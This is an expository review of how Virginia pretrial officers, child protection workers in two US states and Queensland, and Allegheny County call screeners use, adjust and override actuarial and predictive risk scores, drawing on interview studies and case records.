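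There is little evidence on how prosecutors behave. Rengifo and colleagues noted that courtroom research on prosecutors and defence lawyers was much scarcer than research on judges. Only about 20 participants in Knes and colleagues' experiment were prosecutors. *Risk Perception and Risk Communication* had a larger sample of 298, but it combined prosecutors with three other professions and used invented cases, in which nobody had to answer an opponent. Robson says that prosecutors use the same tactics as defence lawyers, though her essay is mainly about the defence. The appeal cases quote prosecutors at length, but these were disputes difficult enough to reach a higher court.

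In a report covering 2022 to 2024, the New Jersey Courts said that the state's eight-year-old system still based release decisions on "an objective set of factors". A researcher could learn more about prosecutors' role in the system by comparing the charges police first proposed with those prosecutors approved, and checking whether upgrades to first-degree robbery became more common after the framework took effect.

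## Pretrial officers who adjust scores before judges see them

Pretrial officers produce risk scores before lawyers can argue over them, often in jails or offices that few outsiders visit. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Sarah Riley found that some of these officers change the score or its recommendation before either reaches a judge. Kelly Hannah-Moffat and colleagues had found a similar practice in 2009 among Canadian probation staff, who negotiated scores.

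### Twenty-two agencies and eight visits

Riley conducted 74 interviews in two phases. In the first, she spoke over Zoom to 26 pretrial supervisors and data analysts in 11 states. She began with places that had won MacArthur Foundation grants to reduce their jail populations and whose plans for doing so included risk assessment. She found that even places with the same instrument used it differently, so for the second phase she chose only Virginia, where every pretrial agency then used the same instrument, software and rules.

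She contacted all 35 Virginia agencies and spoke to staff at 22. Her 48 interviewees in the state were 29 pretrial officers and supervisors, 16 public defenders, a judge, a state employee and a bail fund activist. She also visited eight jurisdictions, where she shadowed officers, attended bail hearings and went into two jails.

She spoke to 29 people from 22 agencies, which is broad coverage, but she must have spoken to only one person at many of them. The visits partly made up for this by letting her hear colleagues contradict each other. She does not count how many officers did any particular thing, but those who admitted to bending the rules had little reason to make it up.

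### From eight facts to a recommendation

The officers' manual, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument* (2021), lists eight risk factors.

| Risk factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Current charge is a drug, theft or fraud felony | 3 |
| Already under supervision, such as probation | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 2 |
| Any earlier adult conviction | 2 |
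| History of drug abuse | 2 |
| Two or more missed court dates | 1 |
| Two or more violent convictions | 1 |
| Unemployed when arrested | 1 |

The total, from 0 to 14, gives a risk level from 1 to 6. A table called the Praxis then combines the risk level with the most serious current charge to recommend release or detention. For drunk driving and non-violent charges, it recommends detention only at level 6, which starts at 11 points. For a violent misdemeanour it does so from level 5, or 9 points. For a violent felony or any firearm offence, 5 points are enough. (Murder and a few other charges fall outside the table.)

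Suppose police arrest a man for illegally carrying a concealed pistol. He has an old conviction and an open shoplifting case, which together give him four points. He paints houses for cash, about 25 hours a week, and he went through drug treatment six years ago. He is not under supervision and has never missed a court date. Six of the eight factors are settled, and only employment and drug history are left to score.

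| Officer's answers | No history of drug abuse | History of drug abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 4 points: release, with weekly meetings | 6 points: detain |
| Unemployed | 5 points: detain | 7 points: detain |

The man gets a recommendation for release only if the officer answers both questions in his favour. If police had arrested him for shoplifting instead of carrying a pistol, even seven points would have led to a recommendation for release, with one meeting a month. The two doubtful answers are worth at most three points, so they can make the difference between release and detention only for people close to a cut-off.

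### Whether the interview takes place

Pretrial officers have to interview defendants in jail, and correctional staff have to bring the defendants to them. Officers in one Virginia jurisdiction told Riley that correctional staff sometimes never offered the interview. The officers suspected that these staff reported that defendants had refused to save themselves the trouble of arranging it. Other staff asked defendants only whether they wanted to talk to the agency, without explaining what it was or what the interview was for. A manager raised the problem with the sheriff without success, partly because the sheriff's office was far from the jail.

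The pretrial officer can also decide that a defendant is too drunk or hostile to interview. Without an interview, the defendant gets no score, which may be worse for him than a high one. A public defender told Riley that when a client is noted as uncooperative, courts hold it against him, though refusing to talk to a pretrial officer has nothing to do with whether someone will come to court.

State records confirm that many assessments never happened, but they do not give the reasons. The director of Prince William County's agency said in Advancing Pretrial's *A Statewide Focus on Pretrial Data* that the agency used to assess about 80 per cent of accused people. Two other agencies did no investigations in the 2023 fiscal year, and the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services ordered them to write plans to correct this.

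### Twenty hours, thirty hours and "the past"

The next question is whether house painting counts as employment. One officer told Riley over Zoom that the threshold was 20 hours a week. He did not care whether the work was taxed, because he thought the question was meant to establish whether a job gave structure to the person's time. When Riley later visited his office, a colleague told her that the threshold was 30 hours and that odd jobs did not count. Only the first officer would record the painter as employed, and that answer alone could change the recommendation for the painter from release to detention.

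The 2021 manual clearly sets the number of hours at 20, so the second officer seems to have been mistaken about it, though Riley presents the difference as two interpretations of one policy. The manual is less clear about odd jobs. It requires someone to have worked "regularly and consistently", and an officer has to judge whether a painter who goes from house to house does so. Better training could correct the mistake about hours but would not settle whether the painter's work is regular enough.

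A history of drug abuse is harder to define. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services describes it as persistent and chronic use, not counting alcohol or marijuana, and says that past treatment may indicate it. The manual sets no time limit, so treatment from six years ago could count. One officer looked for firm evidence such as drug convictions, counselling or a failed test. An officer elsewhere relied on talking to defendants. She had learned to ask follow-up questions because "a while" might mean two or three years to her and three days to someone with an addiction. She said that getting an honest answer depended a lot on the interviewer's manner.

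One officer described trying to get a particular result, which the others were not necessarily doing. When someone was close to the line between a recommendation for release and one against it, he went back to the employment and drug answers to "play with it and change it to see where it falls". Usually this made no difference. When it did, he sometimes gave the person the benefit if he thought that was legitimate, and sometimes didn't.

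This is strategic data entry, which also occurs in child welfare. The officer defends it by saying he made changes only where the facts allowed either answer, and the painter's case is an example. But he looks at the recommendation before settling the facts, when the instrument was supposed to derive the recommendation from the facts. As a result, two painters with the same history could get different answers because he liked one of them better.

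The practice also makes an officer seem to follow the instrument more closely than he does. If he records the painter as employed and free of drug problems, the software recommends release, he agrees, and the case is recorded as one in which he followed the instrument.

Virginia's records could show how common this is. If officers often adjust answers to get people released, unusually many firearm defendants should have four points and unusually few should have five. Scores should not bunch this way among people with non-violent charges, because the fifth point changes only their level of supervision.

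### Fifteen per cent, and a box for comments

An officer who accepts the answers but disagrees with the Praxis recommendation can override it openly. After the recommendation appears, the officer enters a staff recommendation of release, detention or none. If the two differ, the software records the difference and the officer has to give a reason. According to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *VPRAI/Praxis Frequently Asked Questions* (2018), a supervisor should approve each override.

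Each agency must agree with the Praxis at least 85 per cent of the time, but this limit doesn't apply to individual officers. If an agency has five officers who handle 200 cases each, it may override 150 recommendations, and one officer could make all 150 overrides. An officer who overrode freely told Riley that the state had questioned him and reviewed his override rate from time to time, but had never penalised him.

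The report to the court also has a box for mitigating and aggravating factors. An officer can leave the painter's recommendation at "release" but write a paragraph there about the painter's drug treatment and unsteady income that makes release look unwise. The software still counts this as agreement with the Praxis. Riley describes such paragraphs as a way to get around the 15 per cent limit.

That is sometimes too harsh, since the manual invites officers to add facts that the eight factors miss. One of its examples is a note that a defendant's only criminal record is 20 years old. Such a note gives the judge useful context. It gets around the limit only when the officer uses it to argue against a recommendation that the same report officially supports, and a reader cannot always tell whether the officer is doing that.

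Where there was no formal override, staff found other ways to influence judges. One interviewee said the head of the local pretrial service went to judges' meetings, brought cake, and had gotten a narrative by her supervisors included in the papers judges review. The interviewee complained that these narratives were "not based in science or best practices". This is a second-hand account from someone who disapproved, and Riley does not report whether the narratives changed any decisions.

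### Safety, surprise and blame

Some officers overrode recommendations because they had a different idea of safety. The instrument predicts missed court dates and new arrests, but one officer also wanted to prevent overdoses. She described a daily heroin user with no home, job, friends or family who, if released, would "end up right back here or dead". She recommended jailing such people for their own protection.

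Her concern fits the job, because pretrial officers are supposed to look after defendants' welfare as well as report their failings to the court. But detention is a drastic way to protect someone who has not been convicted of the current charge, and she offered no evidence that jail would make an overdose less likely. Riley points out that another officer with the same worry might recommend release and drug counselling. Whether the heroin user was detained could therefore depend on which officer was on duty.

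Other officers used their own judgment when a case was unusual. One gave the example of a person arrested for the first time, for arson. With no criminal record to go on, the officer would recommend release with a mandatory plan worked out with a local services board. Riley counts this as an override, but it may not be one under Virginia's Praxis table. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services classes arson as violent, and for a violent felony at the lowest risk level, the table already recommends supervised release with special conditions as needed.

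More often, officers worried about how a release would look, especially when the instrument recommended it for someone accused of rape, murder or child sexual abuse. Defendants in child sex cases often have no record, which keeps their scores low, but one officer refused to recommend bond for them "based just on the optics of the charge". In Virginia, someone charged with rape who has no record and no open cases can score at most three points, and so always gets a recommendation for supervised release. Officers who object to this disagree with the table that sets the recommendation, so they will want to override it repeatedly.

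Virginia's pretrial officers had some grounds for departing from the Praxis. State law used to presume detention for certain charges, and in 2018 staff told the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services that they were reluctant to follow the Praxis in those cases. The department replied that the Praxis was based on risk and charge and did not account for the legal presumption. In 2021 the state removed the presumption in some circumstances. Officers who kept recommending detention for these charges after that may have feared blame or been used to the old law.

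The officer who most clearly expressed fear of blame always recommended no bond for rape charges. If the man were released and raped somebody else, people would say that pretrial had told the court to release him. The officer preferred to be the more cautious party in any disagreement: "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me".

This is a sensible way for the officer to avoid blame, and it seems harmless as long as the judge decides independently. But judges also want protection from blame. Kentucky judges seem to have got it from the legislature's recommendation against money bail, whereas a Virginia judge who wants to release the defendant loses that protection when staff recommend detention. Although the officer has left the decision to the judge, the judge may feel safer following the officer's recommendation and keeping the defendant in jail, even though the instrument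 recommended release.

One agency dealt with the same fear without changing the recommendations. After "uncomfortable" exchanges with prosecutors, mostly over domestic violence and child sex cases, it printed a disclaimer on every report saying that software had generated the recommendation, which did not reflect the personal or professional opinion of anyone at the agency. This is fairer to defendants than changing "release" to "detain", though a nervous judge may conclude that nobody at the agency supports the advice. The disclaimer is also only partly true, since an officer had decided what counted as a job and as a drug problem before the software ran.

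But one officer told Riley that staff should never override an assessment, because if they administer it with fidelity "the tool will give you the best result". Research on judges partly supports this view, because most of the judges Angelova and her colleagues studied did no better than an algorithm when they overrode it. Even an officer who never overrides an assessment has to use judgment in completing it, such as when deciding whether the painter has a job.

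### Four attributes of an override

Riley uses "override" for all of these practices, including when an officer changes an answer and leaves no record of disagreement. She proposes four attributes to tell them apart. Formality is how far rules, policies or conventions govern the practice. Traceability is whether a record of it exists and identifies the officer. Observability is who can see it happen, and enforceability is whether it breaks an explicit rule. None of the four depends on the officer's motive or on whether the result is release or detention.

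Applied to three of the Virginia practices, they work out roughly as follows.

| | Changing answers to test the result | Formal override | Critical comments beside an unchanged recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Low: no procedure covers it | High: it needs a reason and a supervisor's approval | Middling: the manual provides the box and describes its purpose |
| Traceability | Poor: the final answers remain, but the manual asks for no record of discarded ones | Good: the file holds the officer's name, the date and the reason | Partial: the text remains, but the software counts the case as agreement |
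| Observability | Usually only the officer sees it | The judge and lawyers can see it | The judge and lawyers can read it, but may not recognise it as disagreement |
| Enforceability | It breaks a rule if the final answer contradicts the manual | One override breaks no rule, but too many put the agency over its limit | It breaks no clear rule |

The state's limit applies only to the formal override, which is the easiest of the three to trace and challenge. A strict limit could therefore push officers towards practices harder to see. Riley's account of the comments box suggests that some officers do respond this way, but she did not compare agencies before and after the limit took effect. Allowing more formal overrides and checking the disputed answers more often would also be reasonable.

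The public can see little of this. Virginia's *Pretrial Services Act* requires the court to seal each report when it arrives. Criminal justice agencies, treatment agencies and the defendant's lawyer can ask for a copy, but anyone else needs a court order. Even with a copy, a lawyer will find it hard to spot a changed answer without asking the client about work and drugs and comparing the replies with the report.

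Brayne and Christin claim that discretion moves to less visible places. Riley's findings support this better than their own court interviews do, because she describes specific choices that officers make before the hearing. But she can't show that the instrument shifted discretion to officers. Virginia had pretrial agencies before it had this version of the instrument, and officers may have influenced judges just as much when they wrote reports without a score.

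Her findings also make it harder to interpret statistical research that compares judges' decisions with an instrument's recommendations. If an officer has adjusted the answers, a judge who appears to follow the instrument is partly following the officer. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023), which uses Prince William County records from 2016 to 2019, partly accounts for this by treating both the recommendation and the judge's decision as measures that may be wrong, and wrong more often for one race than another. But such a model cannot separate errors in the formula from errors introduced by the person who filled in the form.

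### What Kentucky gains and gives up

Kentucky gives its officers far less discretion in scoring. It uses the Public Safety Assessment, which needs no interview, and staff in state-run call centres calculate the scores. Centralising this work makes it easier to train staff, pass on changes and check for mistakes. The assessment does not cover employment, so no one in a local office can decide that 25 hours of painting is not a job.

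Scores can still vary when a tool requires no interview. In another state, the pretrial manager of a rural county told Riley that some counties received finished Public Safety Assessment scores while others worked them out from raw data. The state had told each county to use the software's fields however made most sense locally. The categories can also be unclear, because someone has to decide which local crimes count as violent. The manager said that comparing the results would be comparing "apples to oranges".

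Kentucky's officers can also still influence judges after the scoring. The state's Supreme Court directs them to report on each defendant's finances, past conduct, drug and alcohol use, criminal history and court attendance. They can use these reports to persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation, though an argument in a written report is easier to check than an answer changed during scoring. Riley concludes that making the scores uniform may only move the variation to a later stage. This is plausible, but her visits were in Virginia, and she has no comparable observations of how Kentucky officers write their reports.

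She also sees a drawback in suppressing discretion, because it means watching staff more closely and giving them less say in their work. An officer's judgement can be valuable when a defendant is unlike most people in the instrument's data. The arson case is a fair example, because the officer responded to a lack of information by adding support instead of recommending jail. The officer who based recommendations on the optics of a charge is a weaker example, because accusations against people with no record are common enough for a state to write a rule about them.

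The benefits of central scoring also depend on judges, and Kentucky's small fall in detention did not last. Riley doubts that such instruments can guarantee less jailing or fairer treatment, and would prefer a general presumption of release and support services that do not report to the courts. Her interviews show why results vary between offices, but they do not measure how many people went to jail as a result or test whether her alternatives would work better.

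### Virginia drops the interview

Virginia has since moved closer to Kentucky's approach. Three agencies had switched to the Public Safety Assessment by April 2024, and the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services had added five more to the project by September 2025. The department expects to replace the old instrument statewide by the end of 2028. In the 2025 fiscal year, the three pilot agencies assessed nearly everyone eligible, which they had never done with interviews.

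The state's explanation for the change matches much of what Riley heard. The state introduced the last version of the old instrument and the Praxis in 2017. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services now says that this effort lacked officers' support, continuing training and quality checks, and that practice drifted as a result. The department was promoting a replacement when it wrote this, so it had a reason to criticise the old system, but it was also criticising its own work. A state commission had noted in 2018 that recommendations sometimes did not fit the facts of the offence, as many of the officers who overrode them believed.

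The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 526* (2026), approved in April, replaced pretrial officers' duty to interview defendants with a duty to conduct a risk assessment. Officers may still interview defendants when their agency has the resources.

The new system doesn't score the painter's job or his drug treatment, and it drops both questions that the other officer used when he tested different answers. In the pilot agencies, a new table of release conditions has replaced the Praxis. The table suggests conditions once a judge has decided to release someone, but it doesn't recommend release or detention. An officer who feared being blamed for a recommendation to release a man accused of rape therefore no longer has a recommendation to override.

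The comments may survive, because officers must still give the court a report with recommendations. According to *Sarah Riley*, a profile by Stanford's CCSRE, the centre where she worked after her doctorate, her dissertation used mixed methods to study how officers' discretion in Virginia affected scores, detention and defendants' lives. Similar research in the pilot agencies could show whether officers now put into their reports what they used to put into the score.

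Defendants may also lose out if nobody interviews them. The old instrument gave a lower score to people who had steady work or cared for a child or a disabled relative. Without an interview, the judge may hear about these things only from a defence lawyer. Prince William County now provides a lawyer for everyone at the first hearing, according to Advancing Pretrial, so defendants there have someone who can raise them.

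## Child protection workers who complete risk forms after deciding

Virginia's old pretrial form had two questions so loosely defined that an officer could often answer them either way. Child protection risk forms have many more such questions, and workers usually answer them after visiting the home and forming a view of the family. Researchers in Australia and the United States found that workers often made their decision before completing the form, and that some then changed their answers until the score matched their decision.

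### How a checklist leads to a required response

Structured Decision Making is a set of forms for the main decisions in a child protection case. The Children's Research Center in Wisconsin, now called Evident Change, developed the forms. Agencies in more than 30 US states and parts of Australia have used them. One form helps staff decide whether to investigate a report. During the investigation, the worker completes a safety assessment of immediate danger and a risk assessment of the chance of future maltreatment. Other forms cover the family's strengths and needs, and whether a child in foster care can go home.

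The risk assessment has one scale for abuse and one for neglect. The worker adds up the points on each and gives the family the higher result. *An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment* (Jenkins and Tilbury, 2024) lists 28 items from the version used in Queensland. Some are largely factual, such as the age of the youngest child, but others require judgement, such as whether a parent tries to justify the abuse or gives the child enough emotional support.

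The designers chose items that correlated with a family's later contact with the agency, such as a new report or investigation. Such contact is an imperfect measure of maltreatment, because some maltreatment goes unreported and a hostile neighbour may report a family in which nothing is wrong.

Each agency decides what a score requires. The rules were especially strict in "State A", a state that Bosk (2015) leaves unnamed in *All Unhappy Families* to protect the people she interviewed. Once a worker found that maltreatment had probably occurred, the risk level largely determined the next step. At low or moderate risk, the agency referred the family to community services. At high risk, the family had to accept supervision by the agency, and the adult held responsible went on a state registry that barred them from jobs with children and from school field trips. At the top level, "intensive",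 the rules called for the agency to ask a court immediately to remove the children.

In State A, overrides can only raise the risk level. A worker may raise it with a written reason and a supervisor's approval, and must raise it to intensive in certain cases, such as a serious non-accidental injury to a child under two.

### One answer about drinking

Suppose a worker in State A confirms that a mother left her children alone overnight. The mother has just completed treatment for a drinking problem and is doing well. One item on the form is whether she currently has a substance abuse problem. William, an investigator there, told Bosk that he would answer no for such a parent, but some colleagues would answer yes because she had needed treatment.

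In the table, the points for mental health and for the violent relationship come from State A's form. The other points and the cut-offs, three points for moderate risk and five for high risk, are invented.

| Neglect scale | Drinking: "no" | Drinking: "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Current report concerns neglect | 1 | 1 |
| One earlier neglect complaint | 1 | 1 |
| Mother has a mental health problem | 1 | 1 |
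| Harmful relationship with one violent incident | 1 | 1 |
| Mother currently has a substance abuse problem | 0 | 1 |
| Neglect total | 4 | 5 |
| Abuse total, from the other scale | 2 | 2 |
| Risk level | Moderate | High |
| What follows | Referral to community services | Compulsory supervision and a place on the registry |

A worker who answers no can still ask to raise the level if they think the family needs closer supervision. But if the worker answers yes and then decides that the mother doesn't belong on the registry, no override is available, and the worker can lower the level only by going back and changing an answer. That is defensible here because the facts support either answer, but the software would accept the same change for a mother who was still drinking.

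### Deciding first

Philip Gillingham and Cathy Humphreys did ethnographic research in Queensland's Department of Child Safety on four of the forms, which staff used to take and investigate reports. They concluded in *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools* (2009) that staff did not use the forms as the designers intended. In a separate article on the risk form, Gillingham found that workers saw it as "just another form to fill in" and did not use it to help them decide, so it failed to direct services to the children who most needed them.

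Bosk found much the same in the second state she studied, State B, where workers had to complete the risk assessment but did not have to act on the result. Across both states she interviewed 66 workers and supervisors, 35 of them in State A, for more than 150 hours in total. She also spent a month watching workers make decisions. She asked people to talk her through recent cases, including difficult ones, and brought up the forms only if they had not. Most staff in State B described an entire investigation, including other paperwork, without mentioning the risk assessment. Because she had not prompted them, this omission is better evidence of how little the assessment mattered to them than a direct answer would be.

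The workers said they completed the risk form at the end, after discussing the case with a supervisor. One worker, Pat, said the computer would not let anyone sign off on a case without it. Another, Felicia, said that perhaps half of her open cases had a low risk level. Supervisors did not object. One, Agnes, called the forms "more like a confirmation" and said staff sometimes completed them only because they were due.

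Agnes also said that if she ever had time to read everything in a file, it might change the direction of a case, for better or worse. Her staff had monthly targets for visits and written reports, and folders full of other questionnaires. They could also consult specialists in trauma and domestic violence, whose advice they valued. Some of them therefore saw the risk assessment more as extra paperwork than as an affront to their judgement. A small minority found it useful, including Natasha, who used it with her staff when she thought emotion was driving a decision.

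Late completion matters more for the safety assessment, because it is meant to check for immediate danger. Jennifer, an investigator in State A, admitted that she was supposed to do it at the start of a case but did it at the end, when she was ready to close the investigation. She may well have judged correctly during her first visit that a child was safe, but if she overlooked something, she would not have the form's questions to help her notice it until weeks later.

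### A level that staff may raise but not lower

Workers in State A could not ignore the score, because it had consequences. Eleven of the 35 said they made their own decision and then filled in the form. Matt said the result almost always matched the decision he had already made. When it didn't, he went through the answers again and might decide that something he had marked as a problem was "not that big of a problem". A pretrial officer in Virginia described the same strategic data entry.

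William said the score conflicted with his view about 60 per cent of the time. He felt obliged to correct it because the result would affect people's lives. Jackie said she and others thought about the registry when they scored a case, and that this was probably one of the main reasons for manipulating the form.

Investigators objected to the form partly out of professional pride, but also because of how it scored families. It counted earlier complaints even if no one had confirmed them, so a family with a vindictive neighbour could collect points while doing nothing wrong. Investigators estimated that between 50 and 80 per cent of their caseloads came from false and personal reports. The form also counted domestic violence on both scales, and it added two points if a parent had been abused as a child, even if the parent had since received treatment.

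*What Counts?* (Bosk 2016, published as a journal article in 2018) examines how the form's items and the override rule work together. Bosk argues that they make the agency more likely to overestimate risk, because the form records problems but not what a parent has done about them, and the rules then prevent workers from correcting for this. Workers told her that about half of the cases they closed without confirming maltreatment had scored high, so she doubts that the form can distinguish families by risk. That inference is less secure, because a family can be at high risk of future maltreatment even if the latest report about it was false.

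The other 24 workers in State A said the score restricted them. Thirteen were comfortable with this, and some were relieved that they did not have to carry the responsibility alone. Eleven resented it but thought they had no choice. Angela had a case in which a father whipped his child and left a bruise. His new wife's history with the agency pushed him into the high-risk category. Angela checked the form again in case she had clicked the wrong button, found no mistake, and let the result stand.

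Supervisors could give the score more authority than the rules did. Dorothy did not want to open a case on a mother, but her supervisor checked the answers and told her to rely on the system. Under the rules, the score was supposed to count only after workers had decided whether to confirm maltreatment and open a case.

Even these workers had some discretion before they reached the form. They had 30 days to investigate, and could use the time to help a family fix a problem so that there would be nothing to confirm. They could also arrange informally for a child to live away from a parent. This separation is more serious than most of what a risk score can trigger, but a study of the scores alone would miss it. Bosk also suggests that workers may sometimes decline to confirm real maltreatment to spare a family the consequences of a high score. If so, a rule meant to keep children from being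 left in danger may leave some of them without help. She has no figures on how often this happens.

*The Goldilocks Problem* (2020), by Bosk and Feely, traces the contrast between the two states to a conflict in the design of the risk assessment. The assessment combines a statistical formula with professional judgement but gives very little guidance on what to do when the two disagree, so each state made its own rule. According to UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?*, the first state used the score strictly and in place of clinical judgement. This describes the state's policy better than its practice, because almost a third of the workers interviewed there had found a way around the score.

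The override rule is a plausible explanation for the difference in behaviour. Workers in State B could disregard a score openly, so they had little reason to alter it, while workers in State A who wanted a lower level could get one only by changing an answer. But State B also had specialist teams and a different approach to supervision, and two states are too few to isolate the effect of the rule. An older Illinois study that Bosk cites adds some support. It found that workers inflated risk scores to obtain services for their clients. Workers in both Illinois and State A changed scores in whichever direction they thought would help the family.

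The workers in State A who adjusted the form were more often white men or people with long experience, while African-American women and newer staff more often said that the computer decided. The sample included only six white men, so this pattern may not hold across the state. If it does, a mother's place on the registry could depend on the confidence and standing of the worker who visits her, which is the kind of inconsistency Structured Decision Making was supposed to remove.

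### Learning the form instead of the family

*Decision-making tools and the development of expertise in child protection practitioners* (Gillingham, 2011) examines the effect on new staff. Its subtitle raises the question of whether agencies are "just breeding workers who are good at ticking boxes". An experienced worker who fills in the form after a visit has already weighed the family's circumstances, so the form only takes up time. A novice may start with the form and collect an answer to each item without learning to work out how a parent's drinking, isolation and money troubles affect one another. The Queensland research found that the forms tended to undermine the development of expertise.

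Some workers in State A said things that fit this worry. Maddie said staff did not decide a case's category because "the computer makes it for us". The computer had only added up answers she had chosen herself, and a worker who forgets this is unlikely to question those answers. But interviews at a single point in time can't show that the form stunted anyone's development. New staff may defer to a score because they have little standing in the office, and may grow more independent later. To find out, a researcher would have to follow recruits for several years, preferably in agencies with and without the forms.

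Completing a checklist may also change a worker's view of a case. Ann, another worker in State A, said that going through the items helped her see that a case was worse than she had thought, or not as bad. Unlike Matt, she used the form to check her first impression.

The expertise that novices might fail to acquire is also often inconsistent. In Lindsey's 1992 research, which Bosk cites, child welfare workers given identical facts agreed on what should happen in only 25 per cent of cases. More than 100 studies in various fields have found that statistical methods predict better than unaided professional judgement. These findings are a good reason to give workers a formula, but they don't show that workers predict better when they fill it in to match a decision they have already made.

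### Whether better training would solve it

The Children's Research Center, which developed the forms, said in a 2008 description quoted by Bosk that the assessments "do not MAKE decisions". Staff were meant to compare the result with their own judgement and the family's perspective, and to discuss any disagreement. On this view, State A misused the tool by tying the response too tightly to the score, and State B by letting supervisors approve forms without discussing them.

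Supporters of such tools often add that poor training and supervision explain the misuse. Agencies can improve both with clearer definitions, worked examples and closer checks on how staff answer. This reasonably explains some of what happened in State B, where several workers did not know what the form was for. A supervisor who asked why a low-risk case was still open would have given them a reason to take the score seriously.

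It is less convincing for State A, which had already done most of this. Workers there received extensive training, completed the form on a computer, and could look up the official definition of each item on their phones, though some never did. Others understood the form well and changed their answers because they objected to the result. More training might even help such workers get the result they want, because anyone who knows the cut-offs can see which answer to change.

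Bosk recommends letting staff lower a risk level as well as raise it, as long as they explain in writing how the items relate to the rest of the evidence. Supervisors could then see some of the hidden changes and challenge them. But staff could also more easily lower the level for a dangerous family, so an agency would need to check what happened to the children in cases where the level was lowered.

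### Queensland drops the risk score

Queensland already let staff depart from the score in either direction. Jenkins and Tilbury examined the records of 17,851 children whom the agency investigated in 2018. When the form recommended intervention, workers opened a case for only 37 per cent of Indigenous children and 39 per cent of other children. When it recommended closing the case, they still opened one for about 6 per cent of Indigenous children and 5 per cent of other children. Some families without an open case may still have received voluntary help.

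These figures are consistent with Gillingham's finding, about a decade earlier, that the form did not guide decisions. They also suggest that few workers, who were free to disagree with the score, changed their answers to make it match their decision. If most had done so, far fewer children would have had a high rating and no intervention.

It is hard to say whether the workers made better decisions than they would have by following the form. About 21 per cent of the children whose cases they opened were investigated again within a year, compared with about 24 per cent of the rest. Either the intervention helped or the workers had chosen the wrong families, and it is impossible to tell which from the records.

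More seriously, among children who were not investigated again, the form had recommended intervention for 49 per cent of Indigenous children but only 32 per cent of others. Most of its items were more closely associated with being Indigenous than with a further investigation. The clearest example was the number of earlier investigations, which partly reflects how closely the agency had watched a family. The department had told staff to apply "a cultural lens" to every tool, but they rejected recommendations to intervene about as often for Indigenous children as for others, so their discretion did not correct the imbalance.

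The department stopped using the risk form after seeing preliminary findings from this research, according to the news report *Queensland child safety department ditches 'racially biased' screening tool* (2022). Child Safety's *Structured Decision Making*, the policy in force since April 2025, still covers the safety assessment and the two assessments of strengths and needs. Workers therefore still complete forms, but they no longer have a risk score to adjust to match a decision.

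Other Australian governments were considering a similar step in April 2024, and New South Wales had used the system since 2010, according to the radio report *Structured Decision Management needs to be abolished* (O'Connell, 2024). In the United States, Evident Change was still publishing manuals for its forms in 2026. With the predictive models that the federal government favours, caseworkers have no answers to change, but they can still ignore the score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that they did so when scores were in the middle of the range.

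## Allegheny County call screeners and the family screening score

Since August 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool on reports of suspected neglect before recommending whether to investigate. The tool is unrelated to the state's sentencing instrument. It takes most of its facts straight from county databases, so screeners have few answers they could change to alter a score, unlike workers who completed checklists after deciding. Researchers have watched the screeners at work and analysed thousands of their decisions, which makes it possible to compare what the screeners said about the score with what they did.

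### From county records to a default decision

Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the state defines it. Screeners decide whether to investigate the other reports, most of which concern neglect. These discretionary reports make up about 85 per cent of the total, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

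A screener takes the call, lists the people in the household and anyone accused, looks up the family's history and runs the tool. The tool collects records on everyone listed, including earlier child welfare reports, court and jail records and birth records. It does not use race as an input. For each child in the home, it estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. It converts the estimates to a scale from 1 to 20 and shows only the highest score in the household, so a boy's history can set the score for a report about his sister.

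The highest and lowest scores trigger a default decision. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 is displayed as "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the software selects no investigation. A supervisor makes the final decision in every case and can override either default, but to close a high-risk report without investigating, the supervisor must approve the exception and record the reasons. The investigator who later visits a family never sees the score.

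The county has changed the model several times. The first version predicted whether a child would be reported again within two years if nobody investigated, and whether the child would be placed in foster care within two years if somebody did. Screeners saw the higher of the two scores. The county introduced a second version in late 2018, after the impact evaluation mentioned in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019). This version no longer predicted new reports, which are an unreliable sign of serious maltreatment, or used public assistance records. Much of the statistical research covers the first version, while the main interviews took place three years after the county replaced it.

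### Thirteen workers and 21 decisions

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports on two visits to the call centre within two weeks in July 2021. The researchers spent about 37.5 hours there and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors, for an average of 47 minutes each. They also sat with all nine screeners and two of the supervisors, who explained their thinking as they worked.

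The screeners took 32 calls but used the tool to make a recommendation on only seven. The two supervisors made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about one every six minutes. These observations are good evidence of how workers reason about particular families, but 21 decisions are too few to show how often workers follow the score.

### What the caller said

Workers most often disagreed with a score because they knew something the software did not use. In one case, the records linked a child to a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. His history seemed to be raising the score, and since nothing else suggested immediate danger, the workers overrode it. In another case, the score was low, but the workers chose to investigate because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative who was not in the model's data.

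Screeners were especially wary of what they called retaliation reports, in which separated parents repeatedly report each other. Each call can raise the score, as unconfirmed complaints did on State A's risk form. Since 2018 the model has included the broad type of allegation, such as "Parent/Child Conflict", but a screener can't enter that the caller is in a custody dispute.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) used the same visits in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* and described an even clearer case. A judge had asked the county to look into the family of a child who was locked up. The family had a long record of using public behavioural health services, and the score was 20. The screener wanted to close the report because the child was in state custody and would gain nothing from a home investigation.

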